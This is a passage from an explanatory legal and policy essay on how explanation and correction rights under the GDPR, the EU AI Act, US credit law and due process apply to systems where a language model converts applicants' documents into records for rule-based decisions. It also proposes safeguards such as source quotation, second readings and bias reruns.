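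The directive also lets her ask for a review of the assessment and the loan decision. A reviewer who looked only at the formal record would again find that €680 is 42.5% of €1,600. The review can help her only if the reviewer opens the bank statement or asks her about the transfer. The wording seems to require this, since she can give her own point of view, but these rules have applied for only a few weeks and no court has interpreted them.

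Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the operator to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. An executor that follows rules people wrote may not legally be an AI system. If it isn't, the translator is the only AI in the process, and the short notices about the benefit and the job would fail because they leave out its role. Adding a sentence such as "A language model read your CV and recorded four years of experience" might be enough, because the article does not clearly require an explanation of why the model recorded that figure. For the loan, Article 86 probably adds little to the directive and the GDPR.

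Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and an operator might argue that a translator is not one. The act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble gives the example of AI that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is close to a definition of a translator.

In its draft, the Commission reads this exemption narrowly. The exemption does not cover software that makes a value judgment about data relevant to the decision, or any listed system that profiles people. If several AI systems together influence a decision, the Commission would assess them as a whole, so that a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The draft also excludes preparatory functions that feed outputs with a material influence on an individual case, as the translator's record does here. That exclusion would apply even if the operator's executor isn't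 an AI system and there is nothing to combine.

The European Commission gives examples on its AI Act website. Software that summarizes medical reports for a benefits decision can be exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A system that processes application data, checks them against outside databases and generates a decision on eligibility is high-risk. The system that handled the woman's benefit application was much like the second example, because nobody looked at her bank statement. If a clerk had to read the statement as well as the record, the translator might be exempt, in which case she would have no claim under Article 86.

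The guidelines are not binding, although Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Timing is another difficulty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponement to December 2027 covers both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of companies that provide or use them. This strengthens the argument that Article 86 has no practical effect until then.

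### What would a public body have to add?

Of the three operators, the benefit office must give the woman the fullest explanation. In the United States, a notice must give enough detail for her to prepare a response. The short notice, "income €2,100", would probably fail this test. The office could argue that she can answer it by saying she earns €1,600, but she would have to guess where the other €500 came from, and she might not connect it with her brother's loan. The Idaho court wanted to know which document had led an assessor to change a score, so it would probably have wanted the notice to name the bank statement. An itemized notice that also cited the legal provision would probably pass.

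Even a perfect notice would not make the office's refusal lawful. On appeal, the office would have to defend classifying the loan as income, which it couldn't do under its own rules. It also couldn't blame the language model if other courts follow the Tennessee ruling that an agency is responsible for its software's mistakes. US credit law generally gives the applicant no similar way to overturn the lender's refusal.

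The French and Finnish rules would be harder to satisfy. The woman would see from an itemized notice what the model had recorded, but the agency still could not point to a written rule under which the transfer counted as income. Having an official check the classification first would solve this problem in Finland and probably in France.

### Can correction do what explanation cannot?

The woman needs to find the false entry and have it corrected, but she may not need to know why the model misread her bank statement. The GDPR gives her rights of access and rectification for this purpose. Neither right depends on Article 22, so both apply even if a clerk made the decision.

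In CK's case, the Court treated a credit profile that the bureau itself had generated as personal data that CK could obtain. By the same reasoning, the formal record is the woman's personal data, even though a language model wrote it. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, takes a compatible view of profiling tools used for online safety. Its *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* divides the tools' work into input, analysis, output and application, and treats each stage as processing personal information.

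Operators also have duties concerning accuracy. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that, under new language in the GDPR, organizations that use profiling should minimize the risk of errors. This language is in the non-binding preamble, but the binding text also requires personal data to be accurate. An operator that never compared its translator's records with the source documents would struggle to show that it had taken accuracy seriously.

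She can prove that the entry "other income €500" is false with a message from her brother, and that "four years of experience" is false with the dates on her CV. The gift to her sister may be harder to prove. She would also struggle to correct an opinion such as "limited experience", or an entry based on one of several plausible readings of her documents.

The executor makes a correction more useful, because the operator can enter the right figure and see immediately whether the result changes. But rectification concerns the data and does not by itself oblige anyone to reconsider a decision already made. The woman would still have to appeal, apply again or use a right to contest the decision. She must also suspect a mistake, and the three short notices help with this because each contains a number that she can recognize as wrong. The US sample reason contains no number, and she has no comparable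 general right to correct a US lender's own records.

Correction cannot entirely replace explanation. Correcting her entry would not tell her that the model had relied on a surname, or that the lender had instructed it to treat every unexplained transfer as a debt. She would need an explanation of the translator to learn that, and without one the translator would make the same mistake with the next applicant.

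The verdicts in the table are for itemized notices that also disclose the language model's part, and all of them are inferences.

| Standard | What it requires | What the executor supplies | What the translator leaves unexplained | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific, accurate principal reasons | The ratio that led to the refusal | Why the model recorded the transfer as a repayment | Passes, even with the short notice (high confidence); probably fails if a hidden factor such as a surname affected the reading (moderate) |
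| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied, in a form she can understand | The rule, the entries and exact counterfactuals from the record onward | The principle behind a classification | Probably passes (moderate); fails if courts demand the model's own principles |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic and risks of automated processing, and a human review on request | The logic of the assessment after translation | How likely a misreading is, and why this one happened | Passes if the lender explains the risk and the reviewer checks the documents (moderate) |
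| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The main elements | Why the model wrote a particular entry | Probably passes (moderate); whether the right already applies is uncertain |
| US due process | Enough detail to prepare a response, and a chance to be heard | The calculation and the legal provision | Why the model chose its reading, though it can cite the document | The notice probably passes (moderate); the refusal itself should fail on appeal (high) |
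| French and Finnish rules on automated public decisions | Control of the processing and a detailed explanation in France; rules that people wrote in Finland | Written rules that the agency controls | The unwritten rule for classifying a transfer | Probably fails unless an official checks the classification (moderate for Finland, low for France) |
| GDPR access and rectification | Access to personal data and correction of false entries | A record in which she can find the entry, and a quick recalculation | Whether other entries or other people's records contain the same mistake | She can probably have a false fact corrected (high), but not necessarily an opinion or an ambiguous reading (low) |

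## Which gaps in the law could such a system use, and what would close them?

An operator could comply with several of these laws in good faith and still not tell the woman that a language model had misread her bank statement. A lender that buys a two-stage system, sends the standard notice and answers anyone who asks for more may well believe it has explained everything, because every sentence it sent was true.

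### The explanation can start after the mistake

If Regulation B requires a lender to name only factors from the formal record onward, the lender can cite excessive repayments without mentioning the gift to the woman's sister. A less transparent system might give it less room to do this. A single model that went straight from the bank statement to a refusal would produce no ratio, so the lender would have to look for its reasons in the statement itself.

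The lender's best reply is that a wrong ratio is easy to recognize. This is true if the notice includes the figure, but the official sample phrase doesn't include it.

Colorado's law has a similar gap. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts simple spreadsheets and summaries, calculators, and "clerical uses". A company could argue that its system falls under these exemptions, but they are unlikely to cover a translator whose entry turns an approval into a refusal.

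### A true reason can hide a false one

Many programs stop at the first rule an applicant fails, so the order of the rules determines which reason she learns. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than a year, and anyone with an undisclosed debt. An applicant moved six months ago, and the translator has wrongly recorded her transfers to her sister as a debt. If the program checks the address first, her notice gives only the address as the reason. She waits six months and applies again, and the lender refuses her because of the wrongly recorded debt.

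A lender could exploit this by putting indisputable rules at the top. Its notices would be faithful and draw fewer complaints.

But US lenders must give all the principal reasons, and a rule that is enough by itself for a refusal is surely one of them. The gap is wider under laws that require only the "main elements" of a decision, or when there are more reasons than fit in the notice.

### Some rights depend on a request or on full automation

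A two-stage system makes a superficial human check look adequate, because a clerk can confirm the sum in seconds without opening the bank statement. The office could then argue that a person made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

The best answer to the argument that human involvement exempts a system is the Amsterdam judgment against Uber, in which the court disregarded checks that were only symbolic. Newer EU laws also make the argument less useful. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that a provider can't remove an AI system from the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement.

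Another obstacle is that the woman has to ask for some of the information. In the EU, she has to request information about the logic, and in Colorado, the name and version of the tool, its developer and the sources of her data. If she doesn't ask, the short notice may be all she gets. Yet the itemized version exists as soon as the executor has run, and a template could print it for every applicant at almost no cost.

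### A vendor can claim secrecy

A lender might buy its translations from another company and receive only a finished figure, such as repayments of €680. The lender could not then tell the woman which transfers the vendor had counted, and the vendor could claim its instructions to the model as a trade secret. Colorado requires vendors to give their customers the information they need for the notices. But a vendor can withhold trade secrets if it says so, and the lender can withhold them from the applicant on the same condition.

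Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold what the applicant needs most. The vendor's instructions may be valuable to a competitor, but the entry "€200 to sister, repayment" comes from her own bank statement. In the EU, the vendor would have to let an authority or court weigh its secrecy claim. A lender can also avoid the problem by buying only translators that return the source of each entry.

### The applicant has to notice

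Appeals and corrections usually start when someone spots a mistake. Mistakes that nobody spots produce no complaints, and an operator can take the lack of complaints as a sign of accuracy. The woman may miss a mistake because she is ill or assumes that the office has added up her income properly. She also has little reason to report an error in her favor, although an agency may later demand the money back.

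Still, two-stage systems deserve the most credit here, because an itemized notice shows the wrong entry to the person best placed to correct it. An opaque model could make the same misreading when computing a score of 540, and she would have no way to find it.

### Do human clerks do better?

A clerk who misreads a bank statement can't fully explain why she misread it either. Such mistakes are common enough that US auditors have codes for them. In SNAP, the main US food aid program, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases, interview the recipients again and record the cause of each payment error. The causes include two kinds of mistranslation by people, "data entry and/or coding error" and "reported information disregarded or not applied".

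*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these audits to estimate errors in 48 states and Washington, D.C. In 27 of the 49, overpayments and underpayments came to at least 6% of benefits in the 2024 fiscal year. This rate includes cases where recipients failed to report a job, so it doesn't measure clerks' errors alone. It leaves out people whom an agency wrongly refused, because the auditors sampled only households that were receiving benefits.

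The translator should therefore be compared with a clerk who also makes mistakes, but we can't tell from the audits which of them makes fewer. The clerk does have some advantages, since she can phone the applicant to ask about the €500, and her bad habits affect only her own files, whereas one language model might read every file in a state.

A readable record and a transparent program together help the applicant, whoever fills in the record. A clerk who typed the same entries into the same executor could send an identical itemized notice, so the notice isn't an advantage of the language model either.

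### When the fact is a judgment

An itemized notice is much less useful if the entry is "unstable employment". Suppose the woman has had three employers in two years because one closed and another moved abroad. She can send her contracts, but no document proves that her employment was stable. Colorado's law doesn't require companies to correct opinions, so she might not be able to have the entry changed even if it is unfair.

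The operator designs the formal record, so it decides how many entries are judgments of this kind. It could make a system much harder to challenge without changing the model.

One repair is to have the translator record only what a document can confirm, and to put the judgment in the executor:

employers in the last 24 months = 3

more than 2 employers in 24 months → unstable employment

The woman can check the figure of 3 against her contracts, and a regulator can ask the lender why it set the limit at 2. But the rule treats someone whose employer closed the same as someone who was repeatedly dismissed. If that is too crude, a person should make the judgment and give reasons for it.

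The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its draft. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can escape the high-risk rules if the handler must review the information, but one that answers the handler's legal questions about the applicant's eligibility can't.

### Showing the source and asking the applicant

A simple safeguard is to make the translator quote the passage behind each entry, then have an ordinary program check that the passage exists. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a check of this kind for rules that a language model extracts from a document. The program keeps a rule only if its quoted source matches the original with a score above 0.85. It also looks for passages that should have produced a rule but didn't, and sends them back to the model.

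On a bank statement, these checks could catch invented transfers and skipped pages. But the threshold would be too lax for numbers. If the score measured the share of matching characters, a 30-character line with one wrong digit would score 0.97. The checks also wouldn't catch the mistake of calling the woman's €500 income, because the transfer itself was real.

A quotation can also mislead. In the system Simpson and colleagues describe, if the model doesn't cite a valid source for a rule, the software finds the most similar passage instead. This helps a reviewer find the relevant law, but the model may not have used that passage.

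Asking the woman before deciding would probably catch the €500. The executor can keep the number of questions small by working out which entries matter. It replaces each doubtful entry with the other plausible reading and recalculates:

g(€500 as income) = refuse

g(€500 as loan) = grant

The result changes, so the office should ask about the transfer. If her wages had been €1,000, the office could have skipped the question, because she would have qualified either way.

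It is unclear how many mistakes applicants would catch. Some would confirm everything without reading it, and an office might later use that confirmation against them, so confirming an entry should not take away the right to correct it. Chohlas-Wood also warns that extra checks before payment could delay approvals and burden people with requests for documents.

### Getting a second reading

Another safeguard is to have two translators read the same file and send their disagreements to a person. It works only if they make different mistakes:

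undetected errors = e × r

where e is the first translator's error rate and r is the share of its errors that the second one repeats. With an error rate of 5%, the undetected errors come to 0.5% of entries if the second translator repeats a tenth of them, but 3% if it repeats 60%. Running the same model again may achieve very little. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answers in all 70 repeats that Simpson and colleagues ran, so a majority vote would have confirmed every one.

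A variant translates the formal record back into plain language and compares it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this on rules about who may use which data. The researchers planted 120 errors that made a rule broader than its source sentence. The check found 109 of them, or 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct rules. The same model had written and checked the rules, so the researchers also tried two checking models from other families. One found 85.1% of the errors and the other 94.6%, with somewhat more false alarms.

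Suppose a benefits office got the same results on 10,000 entries, of which 500 were wrong. The check would find 454 of the errors, miss 46, and raise about 219 false alarms. At five minutes per entry, a reviewer would need about 56 hours to check the flagged entries, compared with 833 hours to check every entry. Real results could easily be worse, because performance on one type of planted error is weak evidence of whether a model would flag a transfer from a brother.

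Automated checks can miss changes of meaning. In an example from Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning even included this interpretation, but the language model that judged the translation did not detect the change.

Chohlas-Wood simulated a related arrangement for SNAP, in which a language model compares a clerk's entries with the documents and flags mismatches for a reviewer. In the simulation, combining these flags with a statistical model that ranks cases by risk brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6%. Where risk scores alone could also do this, they typically required about seven times as much review time.

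But Chohlas-Wood assumed the accuracy of the flags instead of measuring it. The simulated model flags 80% of the errors that the file reveals, and reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors, so they fix 64% of the errors that the file reveals. A reviewer without flags spends twice as long on each part of a case and has a 50% chance of fixing its errors. These assumptions create part of the cost advantage, although the advantage remained after many changes to them. The flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned, just as a second translator couldn't learn from the bank statement that the €500 was a loan.

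The translator should also have the option not to choose. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a checker that can return "missing information" or "manual review required" for each rule. This option is useful only if the model returns those results when it should.

Staff time is the main burden. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that, across about 7,000 checks a language model made on 200 applications, an average of 76% needed no human intervention. A check counted as needing none if it was correct or obviously wrong, for example because of a misplaced digit. An agency wouldn't know in advance which checks needed intervention, so it couldn't have its staff review only the other 24%.

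### Testing the rules and the irrelevant details

Expert review is much cheaper per person when the language model translates rules instead of facts, because one review covers every later applicant. But it catches errors only in the situations the experts think to test, and it won't detect a misread bank statement.

To find out whether a translator reacts to things it should ignore, an examiner can change only a surname and run it again. Since records can vary between runs anyway, she also needs to rerun the files unchanged:

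effect of surname = share of records that change with a new surname − share that change with the same one

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 files, 40 records change when the examiner reruns the files unchanged and 70 change when she replaces the surnames, a difference of 3 percentage points. She would then check whether the extra changes mostly turned gifts into debts for people with foreign names.

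The test takes little more than computing time, but it requires access to the translator, which a vendor might refuse. It also covers only the details the examiner thinks to change. A payment reference in Turkish could affect the model just as a surname could. Veldanda used a similar method to compare the explanations that models wrote, but not their formal records.

### Keeping a record for regulators

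A regulator can repeat these tests, or investigate one woman's complaint, only if the operator has kept the evidence. Contestability argues that asking for the grounds of an unexplained risk score is worthwhile only if the institution kept what it used and someone with authority can rerun the calculation.

For a two-stage system, the operator should keep the source documents, the instructions to the translator, the formal record, the version of the executor and the notice. Recording only the language model's name isn't enough, because a model's answers can change while its name stays the same. Storage is cheap, but keeping source documents such as bank statements for years creates a privacy risk.

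Regulation B already requires lenders to keep for 25 months the recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, which should include the formal record. From 2027, Colorado will require companies to keep for three years the records needed to show compliance. Its law expressly mentions version identifiers and lists of changes, but not the translator's output. Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules apply, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organizations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

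### What the law already requires

| Safeguard | Closest existing requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the source of each fact | The Idaho ruling, when an assessor relied on a relative or a document | The notice has to identify the source, but not quote it |
| Asking the person first | US due process, before an agency stops someone's benefits | Private lenders and employers |
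| A second reading | Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive and Colorado's law | People who don't ask for it |
| Expert review of rules | Finland's law on automated public decisions | Rules that private companies write for themselves |
| Changing irrelevant details | New York City's bias audits | The audits compare groups and don't rerun a file with a new surname |
| Keeping records | Regulation B, Colorado's law and the EU AI Act | None expressly mentions the formal record |

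None of these laws plainly requires a private lender to send a refused applicant the entries in her record without being asked. Lawmakers could add that duty in a sentence or two requiring every refusal to list the recorded facts that decided it and the source of each. They would also have to stop operators from listing judgments as facts. An operator with a well-designed two-stage system would already have the list, but a lender with an opaque scoring model would have to find another way to produce one.
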